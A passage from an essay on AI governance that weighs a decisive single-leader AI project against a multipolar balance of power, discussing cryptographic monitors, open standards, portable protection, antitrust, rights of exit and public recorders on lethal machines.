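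Drago and Laine reply that whoever ran a project like Aschenbrenner's would control both the most powerful technology and much of the economy. They compare the project's promises with the Soviet plan for a temporary dictatorship, which was supposed to wither away but instead gave Stalin a stronger state. The Foresight authors add that rivals might attack before the leader could finish. A decisive lead would also make lock-in easier, since no strong rival would remain.

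Aschenbrenner and Amodei still have a good point that a superintelligence might quickly overturn a balance based on today's defences. But other countries would then have no way to enforce the leader's promises, which is a reason to distrust those promises too.

Supporters of a balance need a way to deal with shared dangers. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Duettmann described an agreement that many parties would enforce together through a network of cryptographic monitors. The monitors would work somewhat like a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals whether a bag contains a bomb but nothing else about its contents.

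William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, worked on a small version of this idea, a prototype called ThinThread that kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The Foresight Institute authors report that the agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections. The episode suggests that privacy may be technically possible but hard to protect from the people who run the system.

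The same authors point to Asilomar, the 1975 conference linked to scientists' voluntary halt to some genetic engineering experiments. They argue that if 99% of people accept safety limits, those people can deal with the other 1%. That may be true of many inventions, but the 1% could cause a catastrophe with a contagious disease.

### Keeping a balance open to change

A balance of power is easier to revise if people can change suppliers, rulers and rules without having to win a war. None of these proponents offers a complete design for this, but several of their proposals would help.

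| Design | What it lets people change | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Open standards | The company that makes a product or service | Buterin |
| Portable protection | The supplier of their AI or security tools | Drago and Laine |
| Antitrust rules | The firms that dominate a market | Drago and Laine, alongside other measures |
| Rights of exit | The group or system they belong to | Miller, Peterson and Duettmann |
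| Votes for groups that change with membership | The influence of each group | Weyl and Tang |

In *Balance of power*, Buterin praises the European Union's rule requiring phones to use the same kind of charger. He also likes software that works with a large platform without its owner's permission, such as an alternative app for reading a social network. He suggests taxing products more heavily the more closed they are. These measures would make it harder for a company to turn an early lead into permanent control.

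The Foresight Institute authors want the rules of their defensive shield to be open source, so that every party can test them before anyone turns the shield on. They mention that the United States shared its safeguards against unauthorised nuclear launches with other nuclear powers, since everyone is safer if nobody launches by accident.

Portable protection would weaken suppliers' leverage. In the earlier example, the smallest power needed a defensive advantage of 10 to hold off the largest, and had 12 with its supplier's updates and 8 without them. If the advantage fell steadily from 12 to 8 over the year after updates stopped, the smallest power would have six months to find another supplier. The supplier's threat to stop updates would therefore be much weaker if switching took three months than if it took a year. Drago and Laine support measures that would help people switch, including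 open models, local computers and people's control of their own data. They see antitrust as useful but don't want to rely on it alone, because governments may act too slowly.

The ability to leave is the most important safeguard for people under a bad ruler, and probably the least reliable. Miller and colleagues define voluntary cooperation to include the freedom not to take part, but a refugee needs another country to admit them. Drago and Laine point out that the main incentive for countries to admit immigrants is their economic contribution, which would disappear if AI did all the useful work. A right to leave would then require other countries to promise to let people in, and none of these proponents explains how to secure that promise.

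People could agree on some of these changes gradually. The Foresight Institute authors propose that every machine able to kill people carry a recorder whose footage becomes public after a delay. They would accept a 20-year delay if that was all the military would agree to, and then try to negotiate it down to five.
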